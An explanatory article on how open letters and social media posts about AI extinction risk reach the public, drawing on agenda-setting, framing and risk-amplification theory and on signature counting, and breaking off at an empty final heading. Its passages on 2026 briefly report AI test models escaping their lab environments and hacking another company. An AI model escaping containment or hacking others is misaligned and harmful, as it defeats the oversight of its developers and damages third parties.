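# How open letters and viral posts bring AI extinction warnings to public attention

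## What is being spread, and by what route

AI researchers, company heads and campaigners warn that artificial intelligence could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently crippled. Since 2015 these warnings have reached the general public mostly through open letters, which are influential mainly because of who signs them, and more recently through social media posts by people inside AI companies. The texts tend to be short, and one of the best known is a single sentence. They reach readers through organisers, newsrooms and social platforms, and some also reach legislators.

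The claim is much older than the letters. The English writer Samuel Butler published a version of it in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, and in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Yet *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which used crowd workers to rate thirty years of news articles about AI, found that optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds became more common after 2009. A history of British coverage on a University of Nottingham blog dates media attention to "existential risk" to 2012, when the astronomer Martin Rees and others set up a centre at Cambridge to study it.

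The idea that AI could cause human extinction is old, but news coverage of it comes in bursts. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reviews a study that found news coverage of ChatGPT and similar systems spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. For extinction warnings, a letter or a post usually triggers the coverage.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People could survive such a collapse but never recover, for example if they permanently lost control over their own future. A war that kills hundreds of millions is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors can rebuild. With AI, the usual worry is that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, might pursue aims that nobody intended, and that people might be unable to stop it. Specialists disagree widely about how likely this is. Evan Hubinger,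 who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Fortune (2026). In *Existential Risk?*, a June 2023 column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the writer struggled to see any meaningful risk of extinction and pointed to harms such as bias instead.

Six texts carried warnings about advanced AI to a wide public between 2015 and 2026:

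| Date | Text | What it asked for or warned of |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | Research-priorities letter | Research to keep AI "robust and beneficial" |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority |
| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it |
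| 4 March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | 33 principles for keeping AI under human control |
| 8 September 2026 | Resignation thread | A departing Anthropic researcher's alarm at the race between AI companies |

These texts differ widely in content. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) referred to "potential pitfalls" and never mentioned extinction. The press still covered it, and Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed thirteen outlets, including the BBC. Only the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) mentions extinction in the text that people signed. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) deals mostly with children, jobs, liability and concentrated power, and its demand to prohibit superintelligence is one of many principles. The table includes only a selection of cases.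 Fortune counted the September 2026 thread as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from leading AI companies since 2023, and one of the others was a letter that more than 1,100 employees signed in July 2026.

### Salience, agenda-setting and framing

Salience is how prominent an issue is in the news or in people's minds, as distinct from what they think about it. People who find AI harmless and people who find it lethal may both think about it constantly. The usual measure for news is the volume of coverage. The Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press, used counts of online stories from the Media Cloud database to see how newsrooms were covering ChatGPT. Volume can mislead, though. According to the DeepLearning.AI column, the May 2023 statement received widespread coverage, while CNN (2023) complained that news organisations had treated it as just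 another headline. Both may well be right, since many outlets can carry a story without any of them making it the top story.

Agenda-setting is the effect in which people judge issues to be more important because they get more coverage. McCombs and Shaw published the founding test in 1972, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied most of the town's campaign news. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in major news items and the importance voters gave those issues was +0.967. McCombs and Shaw took their central idea from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote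 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study compared only a handful of issues, which made a near-perfect match easier to get. It also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so it leaves open whether any individual reader followed any particular paper. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove the effect. Editors may follow the public's worries as well as lead them. If the hypothesis holds for AI, a month of prominent stories about an extinction letter should move AI up the list when pollsters ask for the country's main problems, though the hypothesis does not predict whether people will believe the letter.

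Framing is the choice of which side of an issue a story puts forward. The May 2023 statement shows this unusually clearly because it is so short. It asked that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which is a claim about what deserves attention. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which reads as a claim about size, and credited the warning to "Top AI Scientists". The German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) attributed it to executives. Both descriptions fit the list of names, but a reader is likely to hear expertise in a scientist's warning and suspect a motive behind an executive's. A week later, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reported critics' view that industry leaders were hyping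 the threat to look both all-powerful and responsible while their products continued to cause harm.

Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field moved towards framing, from studying how prominent issues are to studying how prominent their attributes are, meaning the features of an issue that stories dwell on. Danger is one such attribute of AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it. The paper uses "frame" in the linguist's sense of the scene that a word calls up. The trigger words include "safe" as well as "risk" and "harm", so an article reassuring its readers could count too. The paper also found more references to "AI risks" that did not specify the risks.

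### Signals and stations

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a model of the route itself, which none of these three ideas describes. Kasperson and colleagues built the model for hazards such as nuclear power and chemical waste, to explain why risks that technical experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. Their leading case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and brought stricter rules and stronger opposition to nuclear power. They also gave opposite cases, such as indoor radon and smoking, where a serious and well-documented hazard left the public fairly calm.

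The model borrows from communications theory. A risk event, such as an accident or the discovery of a leak, gives off signals. These pass through "stations" such as scientists, risk-management agencies, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends and colleagues. Each station filters the signals, strengthens or weakens those it keeps, adds its own and sends on a new message. A signal can change twice at one station, first when someone takes it in and again when they retell it. People's responses then have secondary effects, such as political pressure, new regulation, higher insurance costs or a loss of trust in related technologies. News of these effects can start the process again.

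Kasperson and colleagues list four properties of information that make a signal likely to grow: its volume, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words and images call to mind. They add that a message from a group of Nobel laureates may win attention, and that a prestigious source can, for a while, make up for trivial factual content. They wrote this decades before the first AI letter, but it describes a one-sentence statement signed by many professors rather well. They also single out events with high "signal value", which people read as a sign of worse to come. One of their examples is an official who resigns on grounds of conscience, which leads the public to infer that the managers are hiding something.

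"Amplification" is a neutral term here. The 1988 article explicitly rejects a division between a "true" risk and a socially "distorted" one, and a warning that is amplified at every station may still be correct.

An AI letter fits the scheme except at the start, because the central event, human extinction, has not happened and nobody could report it if it did. Lesser events take its place, such as the release of a more capable model, or the cases in the summer of 2026 when systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments. The scientist learns of these events, along with experiments, papers and arguments, and passes on a signed judgement that the danger is serious, with most of the reasoning left out.

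The campaigner collects many such judgements, from people who often agree on little else, and sends out a single text they can all sign, along with a list of names and a press release. The text leaves out their disagreements. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message of the May 2023 statement.

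Reporters turn the text and the names into a story, with a headline and an order of importance that the campaigner did not choose. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter about the October 2025 statement, begins its list of signatories with eight Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opens with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Reporters also reword the campaigner's text and add points of their own. Fortune (2023) said that the pause letter raised the prospect of AI on a path to superintelligence, a word that the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) uses only in a footnote, in the title of a book. The same report pointed out that the letter called for a "verifiable" moratorium without explaining how anyone would verify it.

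Readers can also pass on a story or post by sharing it with a comment or mentioning it to a colleague, though most often they don't. Officials see the coverage and get some impression of how worried voters are, and they respond with speeches, hearings and bills. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said, the day after the September 2026 thread began, that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Newsrooms then cover such announcements as new events.

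This helps explain the bursts of attention. The argument that AI might end humanity isn't tied to a date, so a newsroom has no particular reason to run it on any given day. A letter provides a date, signatories and a few people to picture in the story. It gives newsrooms an occasion to cover the risk, as an accident does for nuclear power.

### Description without prediction

This account is easy to give after the fact but would have been hard to give beforehand. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this, calling their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaving it to "the test of time" whether a full theory could predict how the public would respond to a new risk. Nearly a quarter of a century later, Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, still called it a conceptual framework. Because stations can weaken signals as well as strengthen them,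 almost any outcome is compatible with it. The May 2023 statement had eminent signatories, a dramatic claim, the image of nuclear war and a loud dispute among experts, which is everything on the 1988 list that a sender can supply. If CNN was right that the response was muted, the framework can explain this as newsrooms weakening the signal, but it could have explained the opposite result equally well if they had devoted their front pages to the statement.

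Tests of the framework lend it some support. *Social amplification of risk*, an early study of 128 hazard events, found that amplification substantially shaped their social and economic impacts. It also found that amplification varied systematically with the characteristics of the hazard, which would be necessary for the framework to make predictions. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and perceptions of the risk grew as the message was passed on. The experiment tests one part of the process under controlled conditions, but it leaves out newsrooms, campaigners and legislators.

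Reactions to AI extinction warnings are also harder to judge than reactions to nuclear waste, because an observer needs an independent estimate of the harm to call a reaction too large or too small. The puzzle in the 1988 article comes from cases where technical experts had supplied such an estimate, and researchers could compare coverage of the 128 events with their physical consequences. Experts' estimates for AI range from negligible to more than one in ten, so an observer can measure how far a warning spreads but has no agreed figure to compare it with.

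## How AI letters are written, signed and released

Organisers do most of the work on an AI letter before the public sees it. They write the text, privately ask prominent people to sign it, build a website with a form for further signatures, and prepare a press release with quotations for reporters to use. Reporters often receive this material early under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. When the embargo ends, the stories appear together, and the news is mostly who has already signed. Some organisers then let anyone sign, while others accept only experts, or only employees of certain companies.

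The hardest of these choices is how much to ask for, because organisers cannot fairly change the text once people have signed it. Of the three best-known letters, the one from March 2023 asked a small group of companies to take a specific action, the one from May 2023 asked for no action, and the one from October 2025 asked for a ban and set conditions for lifting it.

### The pause letter

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023. The letter calling for a pause is dated 22 March, and the press reported it on 29 March. Its organiser was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other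 signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

The letter runs to just under 600 words. The Future of Life Institute's main demand was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The institute also raised questions about propaganda, jobs and the loss of control over civilisation, called for shared safety protocols with outside auditors, and listed policies ranging from watermarking to liability for harm. A separate paper with more detailed policy recommendations followed on 12 April.

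Including a specific number in an open letter invites people to argue about it. Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the text of the letter on a discussion forum as *FLI open letter*, and one commenter there called the six months "entirely arbitrary" and complained that the drafters never explained what GPT-4 could do that made the matter urgent. Another guessed that six months was about as long as the leading companies might tolerate, and that the timing depended on when the institute had recruited a few big names. A third quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had asked why it wasn't six weeks or six years. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was also imprecise. In its FAQ, the institute suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run, so that a pause could apply above some threshold, but the letter set no threshold.

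By the morning of 29 March, Fortune had counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. Bengio, Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had also signed.

Some of the signatures on the letter were fake. Someone shared it on social media while it was still under embargo, and pranksters found the form. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, and Bill Gates both appeared near the top of the list before the official release. Altman's name caused particular surprise because he appeared to be calling on his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. After the release, Altman's name appeared again, along with the rapper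 Ja Rule's. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which drew on the Guardian's reporting, also listed the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the fake signatures. LeCun said publicly that he did not support the letter.

The institute then kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its checks caught up. It explained this in a notice on the page and said it had verified the names near the top directly. In *FLI open letter*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter described how the volunteers behind an earlier letter had avoided the problem. They added names in batches every hour or two and held back any that looked doubtful until they had checked them. This method is slower and loses some momentum on the one day when it matters.

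A handful of prank signatures among a thousand names cast doubt on the rest. Several people who work in AI told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of the list, and a Reuters reporter separately confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed.

The number of signatures is also unclear. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 on 31 March. In the FAQ, dated the same day, the institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. The institute may have raised these figures later, since the FAQ was a live document, or it may have counted people whose names it had not yet displayed. By 2026 the letter's page showed 31,810 signatures.

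### One sentence

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement contains no demands on companies or governments, and no date, probability or account of how AI might kill anyone.

The Center for AI Safety explained the statement's purpose in a short preamble, which DW pointed out was more than twice as long as the statement itself. It wrote that people can find it hard to speak openly about the gravest dangers of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement might overcome this. The center also wanted to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. Suppose a professor and a colleague both privately worry about extinction but keep quiet for fear of looking like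 cranks. Both could learn from an anonymous survey that the worry is widespread, but neither would know who shares it or whether the other had read the survey. A public list of eminent names that everybody in the field has seen solves both problems, so the professor can raise the subject with less risk.

Every extra clause in a text gives somebody a reason not to sign it. Hendrycks made this point in his remark about dilution, and the list of signatories supports it. A researcher who thinks a pause would be futile can accept the 22-word statement, and so can a company head who would fight a pause or a disarmament official with no opinion about training runs. The Center for AI Safety could therefore name Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in its press release, although their companies were among those that a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have hurt most.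 The full list also includes professors from Tsinghua University, an Apollo 9 astronaut, a former president of Estonia, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the musician Grimes. The Center's website lists Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures", the two groups into which it sorts the signatories.

The Center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact and published only the names of people above a certain level of prominence, which kept the list short. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) counted over 350 names, about a third as many as the pause letter had on its first day.

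### A prohibition with conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which at 30 words is almost as short as the Center's statement and makes a larger demand than the institute's earlier one. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. A paragraph of context above the statement mentions lost jobs, lost freedoms, national security and "even potential human extinction". People sign only the statement itself, so the institute could mention extinction without asking signatories to endorse that warning.

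The release shows how practised the institute had become. Bloomberg published its story at 4:01 a.m. UTC on 22 October, one minute past midnight in New York, which suggests an embargo that ended at midnight. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, contained more than a dozen ready quotations for reporters and a new opinion poll. In the poll, 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which would count people with no opinion as opponents.

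Hardin's list of early signatories mixes people who rarely share a page:

- **Science:** Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell, along with five Nobel laureates
- **Politics and security:** Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff
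- **Religion:** the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI
- **Entertainment and public life:** the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex

Hardin named no head of a leading AI company, though three had signed the Center's sentence in 2023.

The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories when the statement was released. By that evening the Future of Life Institute was advertising more than 15,000 signatures, and within weeks the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000. The statement's site later showed 71,390, and by 2026 the institute listed 134,015.

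Most of that growth came from members of the public, and the signatures vary in quality. The 71,390 included 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by Ekō, an online campaigning group. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, forum user plex (2025) guessed that Ekō applied lighter checks and passed its numbers on to the main total. The Future of Life Institute says on its letters page that every published signature goes through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. It counts a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration. The total is therefore a fair guide to how far the form spread, but the first 800 names are more useful for seeing who backs the demand.

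### What a precise demand costs

Altman could sign the Center's sentence in May 2023 and keep training models without contradicting it. If his signature on the pause letter had been real, he would have had to stop or explain why he hadn't. A precise demand rules more out, which makes each signature more informative but also drives away people who would have to act on it. Those people will sign a vague text, but it is then hard to say what they have agreed to.

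The superintelligence statement is fairly loose, though it sounds precise. Russell said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Bengio spoke of what the world must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while Fry thought there was no need to pursue it. The words "not lifted before" fit all these positions, because someone who wants superintelligence eventually can read the text as a safety test, and someone who never wants it can expect the test to fail. The definition also varies slightly. Superintelligence outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks in the context paragraph, but on "most" of them in the press release.

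The Center's newsletter reports that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and others objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work and ignored how difficult one would be. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus gives people a motive to work out the details. That is a reasonable defence of a first statement, though the drafters did not specify who would judge the consensus or how much public support would count as strong.

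In July 2026, employees of the AI companies used *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the signatories wanted only the option of slowing down later, not a stop. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the text. The timing helped, because OpenAI had disclosed only the week before that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

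The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, judged that the drafters had got as much into the letter as they could without losing signatories. He credited them with separating the groundwork from the intervention, choosing "pacing" over words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and leaving the full scale of the danger unstated. Signatories who wanted to go further could add a personal comment, which committed only its author and so allowed the shared text to stay mild. Seventy-six did, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

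*Pacing the Frontier*, from 2026, also doesn't fit the simple version of the trade-off. Its request is quite specific, yet it attracted the people who stayed away from the pause letter. Specific requests put signatories off mainly when they would bear the burden themselves. The pause letter required companies to act at once, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* asks a government for something to be used later.

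The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) describes a more detailed open letter from October 2026, by 400 scientists in 34 countries. They wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious security incidents, and they called the companies' voluntary commitments insufficient.

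Raw totals don't reveal any of this, because the organisers let different people sign:

| Text | Who could sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Anyone | Over 1,100 on the first day; 31,810 by 2026 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Experts and public figures | Over 350 at release |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Anyone | Over 800 at release; 134,015 by 2026 |
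| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of leading AI companies | 1,134 at release; 1,171 later |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Scientists | 400 |

On these figures, the longest and most demanding text of 2023 drew about ninety times as many signatures as the shortest, the reverse of what the trade-off predicts. But anyone with an email address could sign the pause letter. The wording did affect what kinds of people signed. At least seven of the first twenty people named in *Pacing the Frontier* had also signed the Center's sentence three years earlier, some of them while in different jobs. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, for example, were professors at Berkeley in 2023 and vice-presidents at Meta and Google by 2026.

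### Organisations as signatories

Organisations can also sign a letter, and unlike an individual, each signs on behalf of its members. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 displays the logos of 42 organisations. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA appear beside the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and campaign groups such as Pause AI. The declaration is long, which shows that a long text can still attract a broad coalition. A union can sign because of the passages on jobs and a parents' group because of those on children, as long as neither finds anything it must reject. A union's logo is therefore weak evidence of what its members think about superintelligence. The release again came with a poll. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters backed human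 oversight of AI systems when choosing between pairs of opposing statements.

The best record of what a release achieves comes from a letter criticising the British government's summit on AI safety. More than a hundred organisations and individuals, led by the campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, sent it to the prime minister on 30 October 2023, just before the summit. They complained that the summit shut out the workers and communities whom AI affects most, and that it dwelt on remote existential risks. The organisers gave the story to the Financial Times as an exclusive, then kept a tally of the coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances*. It has 49 entries: 39 online pieces, two wire services and eight broadcast items, including the BBC's six and ten o'clock television news.

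The tally is generous, with separate entries for ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and a trade magazine although their web addresses show they ran the same story. The Economic Times in India, Africanews and TRT World also shared a headline about the start of the summit. Another entry is a letter to the editor, the same kind of material the organisers produce. The organisers say the online pieces "mostly" refer to the letter and its press materials. Still, the list shows how one wire story spreads across many outlets. It also gives the letter's website traffic, which organisers seldom publish, as about 4,600 unique visitors by 6 November 2024 (possibly an error for 2023). A single evening bulletin on the BBC reaches several million people, so nearly everyone who heard of the letter learned of it from the news and never read it.

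### Refusals and rival letters

Reporters also look for missing names. They most often mention LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He disowned the pause letter and did not sign the Center's sentence or the October 2026 letter. The News International reports that he did not sign the last one because he thought the recent security incidents came from engineering failures and did not point to an existential risk. The Center's press release noted that no leaders from Meta had signed in 2023, although a research scientist at Meta AI is on the list. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. A missing name is harder to interpret than a signature, since the person may disagree, have an employer who objects, or never have been invited.

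Within days, four experts whose research the pause letter cited told Reuters that they were unhappy about it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was the first paper in the letter's notes, and its authors published a statement arguing that the harms of AI were already here and came from the companies deploying it, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency and accountability. Another of the four experts, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, objected to how the letter used her work but signed the Center's sentence two months later, which shows that the shorter text could attract a critic of the letter.

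In April 2023, nineteen current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, acknowledged the risks and called for more research and cooperation, but not for a pause. That October, LeCun signed a statement organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Its signatories argued that openly available AI models could make AI safer, and warned against concentrating control in a few companies.

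The most direct reply came in July 2023 from BCS, the British professional body for computing. More than 1,300 people signed its letter, though none was as famous as Musk or ran a leading AI company. They denied that AI was an existential threat to humanity and predicted that it would be "a transformative force for good" if people got the critical decisions about it right. Many who signed the Center's sentence would accept that condition and add that a wrong decision could be fatal, so the two groups disagree less than the headlines suggest.

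## What a signature tells an outsider

The BCS letter denying that AI threatened humanity had several times as many signatories as the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had at its release. Hardly anyone would settle the question by comparing those totals; most readers look at who signed, and give Hinton more weight than a programmer they have never heard of. That is sensible, but even a famous name can be weak evidence, because readers can't see what each person stood to lose by signing, whether the signatories made up their minds separately, or how many others turned the organisers down.

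### What it costs to sign

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why some acts are more informative than others. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, and every applicant will claim to be able. Suppose higher pay is worth three years of effort to anyone, and a degree takes an able student two years' worth of effort and a weak student four. Only the able student will get one, so the employer can rely on the degree even if the course taught nothing useful. Such a degree is a costly signal, an act that is informative because it would not be worth doing for someone who did not mean it.

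A signature is good evidence of conviction only if signing is harder on people who don't believe the warning than on those who do. Signing takes a minute, so the main burden comes afterwards. A professor who signed an extinction warning when most colleagues thought the idea silly risked some ridicule, and someone who didn't believe the warning had little reason to take that risk. The risk shrank as the warnings became respectable, so later signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than early ones.

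A company head who signs a one-sentence statement with no demands risks almost nothing and may even gain. Employees risk more when they ask a government to prepare ways to slow their employer down, although OpenAI and Anthropic removed much of that risk for their staff by endorsing *Pacing the Frontier*. Resigning means losing a salary, so the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 gave up more to signal concern than any signatory did.

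### Ten names that count as two

Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI a 10% chance of being true, then sees ten experts endorse it. Suppose also that each expert is 1.5 times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false, a modest assumption that allows for experts who are often wrong. Using Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, the reader converts the 10% to odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by 1.5 for each endorsement. Ten endorsements multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which gives 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 87%.

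This assumes that the ten experts judged independently. AI researchers read the same papers, work on similar systems and often trained in one another's laboratories, so when one is wrong, others are likely to be wrong in the same way. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, when they interview several people from one household or street. If each pair of judgements has a correlation of r, then n judgements carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.45, ten experts count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.45), or about 2, independent experts. The odds now rise by a factor of only 2.2, and the reader's estimate ends up at about 20%.

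Adding names barely helps. A thousand experts with the same correlation are worth 2.2 independent ones and would take the reader to about 21%.

The 1.5 and the 0.45 are invented for illustration, and the formula strictly applies to averages, so using it for endorsements is a rough approximation. But the whole gap between 87% and 20% comes from the correlation, which a reader can only guess at, so two careful people could reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same list.

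Organisers can make signers' views less correlated by recruiting people who have little in common, as the Future of Life Institute did for its superintelligence statement. This makes the signatures stronger evidence for a claim only if the signers also know something about it. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice probably reached their views in different ways, but neither is an expert on how AI systems behave, so their names add little to the case that superintelligence is dangerous. They are better evidence that the statement's demand has support in both US parties.

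A letter also never shows how many people the organisers asked and how many refused. Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of signing if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, which gives the same ratio of 1.5. A refusal is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false. Ten independent signatures and ten independent refusals would cancel out exactly, so the reader should go back to 10%, but the published list would look the same as if nobody had refused.

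Some refusals do become public. Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, reported that Bengio had asked Richard Sutton, another pioneer of modern AI, to sign the pause letter, and Sutton refused. He had read the main books on the danger and found no argument in them, only people "using all the levers to generate fear". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for many years, didn't sign either, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, that was because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. Even a complete list of refusals would be hard to use without the reasons, because an outsider could mistake Yudkowsky's missing name for confidence in AI.

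### Copying, hiding and coordinating

In a 1992 paper on fads and customs, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described an extreme kind of dependence called an information cascade, in which people copy the visible choices of others instead of using their own evidence. In their model, people decide one after another. Each has a little private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. If the first two people sign, a third with private doubts may reasonably decide that two people's evidence outweighs one's, and sign too. The fourth person and everyone after that are in the same position. A list of a thousand names can then contain the evidence of only two people. A small amount of new public evidence can be enough to reverse a cascade.

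People whom the organisers approach before the release can't see a public list of signatories, though they may still hear who else is involved. In May 2023 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute helped recruit signatories for the Center for AI Safety's sentence. Brownell found that Tegmark's email to Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, had the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". The famous names didn't persuade Brena, who thought it over, felt that something was off, and declined. Once a public form opens beside a list of celebrities, people are much more likely to sign because others have, and nearly all of the superintelligence statement's signatures came through such a form.

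Letters can also bring out opinions that people already held. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people misreport their views when honesty would hurt them socially. In his account, each person will speak up once enough others have, so a few early speakers can lead many others to follow. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. The Center for AI Safety hoped that its sentence would have a similar effect. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, told Brownell that after the 2023 letters it was gratifying "to know that we weren't crazy".

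If Kuran's account fits AI researchers, a jump in signatures may come from people who were already worried rather than from people who changed their minds. Their earlier silence would have been poor evidence that they were calm. Doubters can also feel pressure to keep quiet where their colleagues and funders take extinction seriously. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that plentiful money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, was influencing what junior researchers chose to study.

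In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that people often want to act only if others will too, so they need common knowledge, which public ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts can create. Slowing down AI is a problem of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. A public list can help even if most of the signatories copied one another, since each can see what the others will openly support. The list may therefore be good evidence that a coalition exists, even if it is poor evidence that AI is dangerous.

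### What the signatories meant

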